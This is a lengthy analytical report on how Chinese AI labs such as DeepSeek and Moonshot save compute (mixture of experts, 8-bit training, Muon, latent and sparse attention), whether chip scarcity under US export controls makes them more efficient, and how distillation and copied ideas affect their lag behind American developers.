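A mixture of experts saves calculation but not memory. All 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's model have to be in memory, even though each token uses only 37 billion. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and an H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek therefore spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. In every layer with experts, a token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

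For V3, this communication takes about as long as the calculation. If the chips alternated between the two, they would spend about half their time waiting for data. The H800 makes this worse because its links between chips in the same server are restricted to 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The links between servers are slower still, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip.

DeepSeek dealt with this in three ways:

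- The router may only pick experts in up to four servers. A token's data crosses the slow connection once for each server, and the faster links inside the server pass it on to the right chips. Without this limit, it might have to cross eight times.
- A scheduling method called DualPipe feeds small batches of tokens through the model from both ends. While the data of one batch is travelling, the chips calculate with another batch.
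- DeepSeek avoids splitting single matrix multiplications across several chips during training, because this depends heavily on the links that Nvidia slowed down.

DeepSeek says these measures hide nearly all the communication delay, but 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 handle communication instead of calculating.

Overlapping communication with calculation can at most halve the training time. Developers with unrestricted chips have less to gain from the third measure, but slow connections are a problem for anyone who spreads experts over several servers, so American developers presumably use this overlap too.

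They can also use DeepSeek's code, much of which is public. For V4, DeepSeek wrote a new program that overlaps the two more finely. When serving users on either Nvidia or Huawei chips, it runs 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as versions without this overlap. DeepSeek published the Nvidia version.

### Less precise numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and an H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast. But eight bits can represent only 256 values, so rounding errors can ruin a training run.

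Unusually large values are one source of error. A chip has to scale numbers to fit the 8-bit range. If one number is a thousand times as large as the rest, scaling them all by the same factor rounds most of the others to nearly zero. DeepSeek scales numbers in small groups (128 at a time for the data passing through the model, and blocks of 128 × 128 for the parameters) so that an extreme value affects only its own group.

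Adding up the products creates more errors. The H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it sums 8-bit products, and in DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. To limit this, DeepSeek moves the running total to a more precise 32-bit register after every 128 products. It also keeps the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention calculation, at higher precision.

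DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on two models smaller than V3, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Their loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training. By the Chinchilla formula, a 0.25% higher loss at V3's scale would be equivalent to having about 15% less compute. Even in that worst case, doubling the speed would far outweigh the drop in quality.

In practice, 8-bit arithmetic probably didn't double the speed. DeepSeek's 3.4 to 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second is less than a fifth of the H800's 8-bit peak. Communication, memory access and the parts that stayed at higher precision must have offset much of the gain.

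American developers can also train models in 8-bit arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues say that Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, and claim only that V3 was the first large open model to use it. Meta reported in April 2025 that it was training its Llama 4 Behemoth model in 8-bit arithmetic at 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, almost the same rate as DeepSeek's. Meta reached this rate on 32,000 chips, which is harder than reaching it on the 2,000 that DeepSeek used.

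Four-bit numbers are now common for storing the parameters of finished models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking uses them, according to Chan's testimony to a congressional committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). DeepSeek uses them for the experts in V4. Four-bit numbers take half the memory of eight-bit ones, but on current chips they don't speed up V4's calculations. DeepSeek expects that future chips could make those calculations a third more efficient. Chan notes that American labs and chipmakers are also moving to four bits, though some research has found that very low precision makes models worse.

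### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters at each training step. AdamW, the usual optimizer, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter, while Muon computes the change for each matrix of parameters as a whole.

The training procedure calculates a gradient, a matrix that shows which changes would reduce the loss. A gradient is often much stronger in some directions than in others. If its strength is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a simple optimizer moves the parameters 100 times as far in the first. Muon adjusts the matrix so the strength is about 1 in both, which lets the model also learn from weaker signals. Calculating this exactly would be slow, so V4's version approximates it with ten rounds of matrix multiplication.

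Moonshot reported in 2025 that the Muon optimizer reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the compute, and used Muon to train Kimi K2. DeepSeek trained V3 with AdamW but switched to Muon for most of V4, citing faster and more stable training.

Independent tests have found smaller gains. Researchers at Stanford compared carefully tuned optimizers and found that Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If the advantage keeps shrinking as models grow, it could be negligible for frontier models. Still, DeepSeek and Moonshot probably would not have used Muon for their most expensive runs if they had seen no benefit.

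Muon is also an American invention. Its main inventor, Keller Jordan, published it in 2024 and joined OpenAI soon afterwards, so OpenAI almost certainly knew about it.

### Latent attention

In the attention part of a layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens to find which are relevant, then takes a weighted average of their values. Each layer of V3 does this 128 times in parallel, in units called heads.

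The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change while the model writes its answer, so the model stores them in memory, in the key-value cache, instead of recalculating them for every new token. This cache grows with every token, and the chip has to read it to produce each new one. In long conversations, reading memory often takes longer than the calculations.

With ordinary attention, V3 would store a key and a value of 128 numbers each for each of its 128 heads, or 32,768 numbers per token and layer. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention uses a learned matrix to compress the token's vector to 512 numbers, from which other learned matrices can reconstruct the keys and values for all heads. The model stores these 512 numbers and another 64 that encode the token's position, for a total of 576, about one fifty-seventh as many.

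However, few large models still used ordinary attention. Qwen 72B and Llama 3.1 405B use grouped attention, a Google method in which several heads share the same keys and values. They store 2,048 numbers per token and layer, so DeepSeek's real advantage is about 3.6-fold per layer. It is larger for the whole model because V3 has fewer layers:

| Model | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
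|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with ordinary attention | 32,768 | 4,000 KB | 512 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,048 | 516 KB | 66 GB |
| Qwen 72B | 2,048 | 328 KB | 42 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 576 | 70 KB | 9 GB |

These savings are easy to check because they follow from the published designs. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) also calculates 576 numbers per layer, and 0.07 megabytes per token, for V3's predecessor, V2. DeepSeek says that latent attention performs about as well as ordinary attention. The Korean A.X K2 also uses latent attention, while the K2-Horizon models still use grouped attention.

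V3 can also predict two tokens at a time. An extra module predicts the second token, and the main model checks that prediction while computing the following token. Zhao and colleagues report that 80–90% of these predictions are correct, which lets V3 generate text 1.8 times as fast.

### Sparse attention

Latent attention stores less for each token but still compares every new token with all earlier ones. In a text of a million tokens, most of these comparisons are probably useless. DeepSeek therefore introduced sparse attention in V3.2. A small component called the indexer, which uses little compute, gives each earlier token a rough score, and the model runs full attention only on the highest-scoring ones.

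V4 combines this with compression, using two alternating kinds of layer. One kind merges every four tokens into one entry, so a million-token text has 250,000 entries, and the indexer selects 1,024 of them (512 in V4-Flash). The other kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and compares the current token with all of the roughly 7,800 entries. Both kinds also keep the last 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent text tends to matter most.

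DeepSeek estimates that when processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. The savings shrink for shorter texts, where attention is a small part of the computation. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for V3.2, so it probably needs more compute than V3.2 to answer a short question.

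Brendan Burke, an analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, says that Chinese labs reduced the complexity of attention by an order of magnitude. DeepSeek's figure for V4-Flash is consistent with this, but only for extremely long texts, and the reduction is partly due to the model's smaller size.

Outsiders have confirmed the design but not the size of the savings. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) ran V4-Flash on two Nvidia B200 chips and found the two kinds of layer DeepSeek describes, 21 with an indexer and 20 with the heavier compression. Chan says that Z.ai, a competitor, has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention.

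Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3, using linear attention in most of the layers. Instead of storing every token separately, linear attention keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) examined the released model and found that 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 use a form of latent attention, so only about a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the text. A fixed-size summary loses some detail, which is presumably why Moonshot didn't use linear attention in every layer.

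### Training savings and serving savings

Mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic, Muon and overlapping communication with computation all reduce the chip time needed for training. Latent attention and 4-bit parameters mostly reduce the chip time needed to serve users. Sparse attention helps somewhat with both. DeepSeek turned it on for V4-Flash when training reached texts of 64,000 tokens and kept it on afterwards.

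Making models cheaper to run does less to shorten the capability lag. By Voronoi's figures, halving the cost of running models would free only 11% of MiniMax's compute budget for research and less than 3% of Zhipu's. Lower running costs would help more in reinforcement learning, where generating attempts takes most of the time.

Efficient serving doesn't always lead to low prices. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a cheap substitute for American models. The price could reflect Moonshot's shortage of chips as well as its costs, but it isn't evidence that K3 is exceptionally cheap to run.

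### What American developers do

The leading American companies publish little about how they build their best models, but OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. That model is also a mixture of experts, and it uses 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters, or 4.4%, on each token. Each layer picks four of 128 experts. OpenAI stores the experts' parameters in about four bits each, so the model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Half of its layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, a simpler way to limit the cache.

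OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, compared with 2.8 million H800-hours for DeepSeek-V3. It also said that the model came close on the main reasoning tests to o4-mini, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. The result is less impressive because OpenAI can probably use its larger models to help train small ones. But it shows that an American developer can build a sparse, low-precision model with little compute when it wants to.

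DeepSeek also credits OpenAI, among others, for a small change to V4's attention calculation that lets an attention head give almost no weight to the earlier text when none of it is relevant.

The table compares the main methods. "Probably" means American developers have easy access to the method and good reasons to use it, but haven't confirmed that they do.

| Method | Claimed saving | Outside evidence | American use |
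|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 1.6–10 times fewer operations per token than dense models | others have trained models with DeepSeek's design | yes |
| 8-bit training | multiplication up to twice as fast | Meta reached about the same speed per chip | yes |
| Overlapping communication | up to half the time | DeepSeek's code is public | probably |
| Muon | about half the training compute | speed-up of only 1.1–1.4 times at Stanford | probably |
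| Latent attention | cache 3.6 times smaller per layer than with grouped attention | follows from the design | unknown |
| V4's sparse attention | 73% fewer operations than V3.2 for a million tokens | design confirmed, savings not | simpler form in gpt-oss |
| 4-bit parameters | half the memory of 8-bit ones | follows from the format | yes |

American developers already use, or could easily adopt, the methods that most reduce training compute. The most distinctively Chinese methods change how attention works in long texts, and they mostly reduce the compute needed to run models.

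### How large is the net advantage?

Moonshot's own figures suggest that it is keeping up with American progress but not outpacing it. Moonshot claims on its Kimi site that K3's design, data and training methods together improve "scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is slightly less than the threefold yearly improvement in algorithms that the lag formula assumes for everyone.

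K3 also used five to six times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of K2. Together, the two increases multiply Moonshot's effective compute by about 14 in a year, close to the factor of 15 that the formula assumes for American developers. If these numbers are roughly right, Moonshot's lag should stay about the same, and most of K3's progress came from more compute.

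One way to estimate the total advantage in a single training run is to compare DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GPT-5. CAISI found them about equally capable, though GPT-5 was eight months older. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5 took about seven times as much compute. Over eight months, ordinary algorithmic progress should reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.1 at the threefold yearly rate, or 3.3 at the sixfold rate. That leaves a factor of about two to three that ordinary progress doesn't explain.

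Engineering can explain only part of this. The remaining factor also includes anything DeepSeek learned from American models, and the calculation omits the compute for V4-Pro's post-training. OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed for GPT-5, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too high.

A net engineering advantage of up to 1.5 seems reasonable, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement. It allows for some benefit from better attention designs and from the greater emphasis that Chan says Chinese labs put on efficiency. At the threefold rate, a factor of 1.5 would shorten the lag by 1.8 months.

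The true figure could also be below 1, which would mean that American developers are more efficient. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, so American companies can copy whatever works, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep most of theirs secret. American inventions may therefore stay exclusive for much longer than Chinese ones.

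## Does scarcity itself make developers more efficient?

Scarcity probably makes developers a little more efficient, but less than people often claim. The chip shortage has led Chinese developers to put more work into saving compute, but there is little evidence that they now save more than American developers do. The heads of several Chinese labs describe the shortage as a handicap.

Scarcity also isn't a separate factor in the calculation, because anything Chinese engineers have learned from it is already included in their net engineering advantage, which is probably no more than 1.5x. It is still unclear whether the shortage caused that advantage. If it did, tighter export controls might increase it.

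### Induced innovation

The British economist John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. High wages, for example, encourage the invention of labour-saving machines. Economists call this induced innovation. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* relies on the same idea when it claims that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that China's efficient training methods are a direct result of the US controls.

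Hicks's theory is about what inventors will work on. It doesn't say that they will overtake rivals who have plenty of the scarce input.

A lab with more chips may gain more from saving compute than a lab with fewer. Suppose a new method saves 10% of a lab's compute. For OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it would free 170,000 of them, which would cost about $3 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour. For a lab with 20,000, it would free 2,000, worth $35 million a year. So OpenAI could justify a much larger team to look for the saving. However, OpenAI also has the option of buying more chips instead, which a Chinese lab often doesn't.

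### The 2007 export controls

The best evidence that export controls stimulate Chinese innovation comes from a US rule unrelated to AI. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies the "China Military Catch-All Rule" of June 2007, which restricted American exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but the US government dropped 18 of them after a review. The paper therefore compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, any difference that emerged after 2007 was an effect of the controls.

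Compared with the second group, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the US fell by almost 90%. Their spending on research and development rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods reacted even more strongly, filing more than four times as many patent applications related to those goods.

This is good evidence that controls can increase research effort, but it's hard to apply to AI labs. A manufacturer that loses access to a foreign component can hire engineers to replace it, and they may not need the component for their research, whereas AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. The effect was also largest among suppliers, whose closest equivalent in AI is Huawei, not DeepSeek. And because the study compares Chinese firms with one another, it can't show whether any of them gained on American competitors.

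### Evidence from AI research

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese AI research put relatively more emphasis on saving compute after the controls of October 2022, including on topics such as compressing models and running them with less compute. But ChatGPT came out only weeks after the controls and made the cost of running language models a much more pressing problem everywhere. The study shows a correlation and can't separate the effect of the controls from that of ChatGPT.

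DeepSeek's work on the H800 is a clearer case. The controls had made communication between these chips scarce rather than calculation, and DeepSeek put a lot of work into economizing on communication, just as Hicks would have predicted. But much of that work only made up for the slower links, a loss that a lab with H100s never had.

Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is a similar case. Cunningham thinks its design reflects the limits of Chinese chips. Meituan divided the training work among its chips in six ways and grouped them into clusters of up to 48 machines with fast internal connections, which it says raised training speed by about 30%. Even with these techniques, the model is only about as good as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small models.

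The link between scarcity and DeepSeek's latent attention is less clear. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company studied new model designs to get more capability out of "limited resources". But he also said that the idea came from a young researcher who had reviewed how attention methods evolved and thought of designing an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. Anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without asking for approval, which suggests that the company was not desperately short of compute.

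Liang's hiring may matter as much as his chips. The team behind DeepSeek-V2, the first model with latent attention, included no one who had returned from abroad. Most of DeepSeek's researchers were recent graduates or doctoral students, and Liang said he hired for passion and curiosity. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told investors in 2026 that employees should spend no more than half their time on assigned tasks and could spend the rest on their own research, as long as compute was available. Under that arrangement, the shortage limits innovation because it leaves less compute for employees' own research.

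*Whack-a-Chip* (2024) found that major Chinese AI companies still had access to restricted chips. It also looked for both restricted chips and efficiency gains at Tencent. If a company has both, it's hard to tell how much of its efficiency comes from scarcity.

### What the heads of Chinese labs say

In the 2024 interview, Liang estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same results. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to less efficient use of data. At the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of four adds about six months to the lag. With a 16-fold gap in physical compute, the expected lag would then be about 18 months. This fits the "one or two years" that Liang said people usually gave.

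Almost two years after the first export controls, the head of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known for efficiency, thought that Chinese labs were less efficient than American ones. His estimate counts against the argument that scarcity makes developers more efficient. He also said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

By 2026, Liang apparently also saw an advantage in scarcity. In a leaked transcript of his meeting with investors, published in part in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he says American labs don't develop the capability to keep costs low "because they don't have to do it". He thinks Chinese companies may have a structural advantage in cost and products, but perhaps no broader one.

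Minutes of the meeting leaked in July 2026. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed them when Zhang reported on the leak in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, but they are probably at least partly genuine. DeepSeek suspended its next fundraising round within days of Liang's alleged comments going viral, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*.

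According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, with about a twentieth of their computing power. The lag formula gives about 13 months for a 20-fold gap when both sides have equally good methods, so this lag is not evidence of great efficiency. A 12-month lag would mean DeepSeek was doing as well as expected with about 1.3 times its actual compute, while an 18-month lag would mean it was doing only as well as expected with about a third.

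DeepSeek would look much better if the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro were eight months, as CAISI estimates. It would then be performing as if it had 3.3 times its compute, though that figure includes all its advantages, not just efficient engineering. The lag in the minutes may be longer because Liang had unreleased American models in mind. He was also speaking to people who might pay for more chips, so he had a reason to blame the lag on a shortage of computing power.

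Other lab heads were similarly gloomy at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Speakers put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, and one called even that "highly optimistic". Their reasons varied:

- Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute. Daily demand from users took up the vast majority of Alibaba's, leaving little for long-term research.
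- Tang Jie, the co-founder of Zhipu, said that the gap might be widening, because American companies have many models they haven't released.
- Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, said that Chinese labs were experts at getting the most out of a few chips but lacked the willingness to take risks on entirely new approaches. He was more hopeful than the others and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within three to five years.

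The scores of released models didn't support Tang's remark at first, since the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index shrank in the first half of 2026, but the November scores fit it better. Lin's description suggests that Alibaba's shortage crowded out research, which might help explain why Qwen3-Max was no better than expected from its training compute.

### Open release as a way around the shortage

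Chinese labs can also respond to a chip shortage by letting other companies run their models. If a lab publishes a model's weights, a hosting company in another country can load them onto its own Nvidia chips and sell access. As Mint points out, Hugging Face in New York can buy chips that DeepSeek can't. The lab keeps users interested in its models and can use more of its own chips for research.

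Releasing models openly costs a lab revenue. DeepSeek's licence lets anyone run its models for free, so the company earns money mainly when customers use its own servers, as ChinaTalk explains. But a lab that lacks the chips to serve extra customers loses little by letting other companies serve them.

Chinese developers' behaviour is consistent with this explanation. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers "forked" projects related to language models, or made their own copies of the code to work on. Around major US policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference is only about one extra fork per project every eight weeks, but it was largest around the export controls that directly restricted compute. Chinese developers had another reason to prefer open models, since OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT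 in China.

A shortage of chips can't be the only reason for open release. China's government was promoting open source in its 2021 five-year plan, before the chip controls. Liang called open release more of a cultural choice than a commercial one, and said it earns respect and attracts talented people. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, released more than 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, but it has recently been moving towards closed releases, according to Epoch AI. If companies release open models mainly because they lack servers, those with many servers should be the first to close theirs. Alibaba's recent shift fits that explanation somewhat better than its earlier releases did.

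Open release probably shortens the lag by leaving more compute for research. The estimated 11-fold gap in research compute already includes this benefit, because the estimate is based on how MiniMax and Zhipu actually divide their spending.

### Amodei's trend argument

DeepSeek's low training costs looked like proof that scarcity had worked. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputed this in January 2025. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that DeepSeek-V3 was about as cheap as anyone should have expected. He compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had cost "a few $10M's" to train:

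1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. This figure is Amodei's guess.
2. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before Amodei wrote the essay, so by January 2025 an equally good model should have been three to four times cheaper to train.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet. Amodei puts the difference at a factor of two in compute, which he considers generous to DeepSeek.
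4. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

If training costs fall fourfold a year, V3's $5.6 million final training run would be exactly on trend had Sonnet cost $45 million, but more expensive than the trend predicts had Sonnet cost $30 million. If costs fall threefold a year, V3 would be on trend had Sonnet cost roughly $25–33 million. V3 is close to the trend at either rate, though nobody outside Anthropic can check what Sonnet cost.

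Amodei also points out that American labs had been cutting costs without any export controls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much. At that rate, prices fell about sixfold per year, although prices can fall faster than costs.

American labs have the same interest in efficiency as Chinese labs, because when a new method halves the cost of training, they spend the same amount on a better model. Brendan Burke, the analyst quoted by Osmonbekov, disagrees. He thinks Chinese labs found attention methods that need less compute because they were short of it, while American labs at first "threw" more compute at an inefficient technique. He could be right about long texts, where the most distinctive Chinese methods save the most compute, but American labs publish so little about their models that it's hard to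 know what they did.

Amodei's other argument is that DeepSeek wasn't short of chips. He cites reports that it had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which he guesses was a third to a half of what the major American labs had. But Hopper chips vary in speed. According to *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the 50,000 probably included about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. If the rest were the much slower H20s, the total was equivalent to only about 24,500 H100s, which would make the gap with the American labs about four- to sixfold. DeepSeek also shared these chips with its parent hedge fund.

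The leaked minutes suggest that even this is too high. Zhang reports that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips in 2026, most of them delivered in the previous two months, so it would have had fewer than 10,000 before then. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and it is unclear how scarce DeepSeek's compute was when it made its best-known inventions.

Amodei was arguing for stricter export controls, and his company competes with DeepSeek. His case for the controls would have been weaker if they had caused DeepSeek's efficiency. His arithmetic is reasonable, but it only shows that V3 didn't beat the trend. Keeping up with the trend is still impressive for a lab with much less compute for experiments, and Amodei calls some of DeepSeek's innovations "genuine and impressive".

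### Research needs compute too

Scarcity could make labs bolder. Epoch AI suggests that a lab short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a lab with very large training runs has more to lose if an unproven method fails. Yao's remark about risk-taking suggests the opposite. A failed run may cost a small lab less money, but it uses a larger share of the lab's compute for the year.

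Some research needs few chips. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek's early work on continual learning (models that keep learning after training) mostly requires ideas and many people thinking about them. Researchers need much more compute later, when they test whether an idea still works in a large model. Labs with more compute can run more of these tests, which may explain Epoch AI's finding that many of the most important inventions, including the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

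Some inventions also help large developers more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with the amount of compute, though they found little such growth for many other improvements. Suppose, hypothetically, that a method doubles the efficiency of a small training run, and that the gain becomes 1.5 times as large with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with 16 times the compute would get a 3.3-fold gain, and the gap in effective compute would grow from 16-fold to 26-fold.

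The lag would grow much less, from about 12 months to about 13. The method becomes more useful to the leader every year as its training runs get larger, so the leader's effective compute grows faster. This means the leader was at the follower's current level more recently than the wider gap suggests. Gains that depend on scale count against the scarcity argument, but they don't make the short lag much harder to explain.

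### How to test the claim

A good test would copy the design of the 2007 study. Researchers would compare labs that lost access to chips with labs that didn't, measuring how much compute each lab needed to reach a fixed level of capability before and after the controls. If scarcity gives a net advantage, efficiency should have risen faster in the labs that lost access. If scarcity only changes what labs work on, those labs should have different methods that save no more compute overall than the other labs' methods.

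Nobody has the data to tell whether scarcity itself makes developers more efficient. There were few comparable Chinese language models before October 2022, and most American labs don't disclose their training compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, so any gains also spread to the labs they would be compared with. *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a paper presented in April 2026, found that benchmark performance rose after successive rounds of controls on Nvidia chips. But performance was also rising quickly in unrestricted labs, so the rise alone is weak evidence that scarcity made developers more efficient.

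The evidence is mixed on whether scarcity makes developers more efficient. If Chinese developers moved from the fourfold disadvantage Liang estimated in 2024 to rough parity or a small advantage in 2026, their efficiency grew about twice as fast as that of American developers each year. Scarcity could explain that, but so could learning from American labs. Moonshot's more recent progress looks ordinary, since its claimed 2.5-fold gain in a year is below the fourfold gain Amodei guesses for the whole field.

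Comparisons between labs under the same rules give more support to the idea that scarcity makes developers more efficient. Moonshot needed less than a third of Alibaba's training compute to reach about the same score in 2025, and OpenAI reached a higher score than xAI with about an eighth of the compute. However, these comparisons include only well-known models. Dozens of Chinese companies have few chips, and the ones that used them badly never produced a model that anyone compares with GPT-5.

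The export rule of November 2026 could allow a better comparison. It should hurt labs that rent their chips abroad, such as MiniMax, more than labs with their own chips in China. If scarcity makes developers more efficient, the labs that rent should improve their methods faster than the others over the next year or two. Outsiders can only tell if both groups publish how much compute they use.

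## What do Chinese developers gain by learning from the leaders?

Chinese developers learn from the American leaders in two ways. They find out which ideas work, so they can skip some failed experiments. They also train their models on text from American models, a practice called distillation.

Learning the leaders' ideas and distilling their models both help, but only distillation does much to explain why the lag is shorter than the compute gap suggests, because the expected lag of about 12 months already assumes that ideas spread freely. Distillation probably gives Chinese developers the equivalent of 1.5 to 2.5 times as much compute, which shortens the lag by two to four months. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that distillation shortens it by about 6.5 months, half the lag it would otherwise expect.

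### Copying ideas

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. The o1 announcement showed other labs that training a model to reason at length was worth a serious effort, even though OpenAI didn't explain how to do it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once they knew it was possible. Several labs had reasoning models within months of o1, and some of these took several times less compute to train.

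R1 isn't a clean example of copying an idea, though. DeepSeek was probably more than four months behind, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning, as Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. If that is true, DeepSeek copied more than the idea. American companies can copy quickly too. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after the o1 announcement.

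There is a cleaner case in biology. When Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders learned its general design but few of the details. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that it needed about half the compute.

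The compute a follower saves this way depends on how many experiments it can skip. Suppose the final training run takes a fifth of a project's compute, which is Cunningham's upper estimate, and experiments take the rest. A follower that skipped half the experiments would need 60% of the compute, which is like having about 1.7 times as many chips. If it skipped all of them, it would need 20%.

Followers still pay for many experiments, as the spending of MiniMax and Zhipu shows. A lab may know that an idea works without knowing which data to use or which settings keep the training stable, and it has to test most of these choices on its own models.

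The expected lag of 12 months already includes the benefit of copied ideas, so using that benefit again to explain the short measured lag would count it twice. The lag formula gives a lag more than eight months shorter when ideas spread freely than when they don't spread at all. If new ideas typically took four months to reach China, the expected lag would be about 14 months, and the short measured lag would be harder to explain.

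### How fast is catch-up progress?

Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, because a follower knows the goal is achievable and can learn from a finished model.

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5 in CAISI's tests eight months later, with about a seventh of the compute. At a steady rate, the compute needed to match GPT-5 would fall roughly 18-fold in a year, compared with the three- to sixfold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency that the lag formula uses. But Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, and if the true figure is half as large, the rate would be only about sevenfold.

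DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, showed no unusual catch-up, since its cost was close to the ordinary trend by Amodei's figures. Catch-up may have sped up between the two models, perhaps because of distillation, but two models are too few to tell.

Research on other industries suggests that copying has a modest effect. Epoch AI cites a study in which a 10% rise in research spending by companies with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2–3%. The comparison is loose because the study measured market value rather than capability, but Epoch AI doubts that effects of this size could make up for a tenfold compute gap.

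### Researchers and open designs

China has plenty of people who can put new ideas into practice. Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, according to a chart in Chan's testimony. Lambert considers the two countries' access to talent very similar, and he thinks Chinese labs are probably slightly more efficient because they have fewer resources.

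The United States still has an advantage in attracting the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for prices, the American salaries are about twice as high. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that researchers often carry algorithmic secrets in their heads from one company or country to another, and that such a secret may be only a sentence long. Helen Toner runs a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

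Toner mentions two thefts of secrets from leading developers. A hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from its internal messages in 2023, and a court convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. She doesn't link either theft to a particular Chinese model.

Chinese labs also learn from one another. Once one lab has published a design that works, the others don't need to repeat the experiments that led to it. Z.ai uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, for example. R1's success also encouraged other Chinese labs to publish their weights, and Baidu gave up its policy of closed models, citing DeepSeek.

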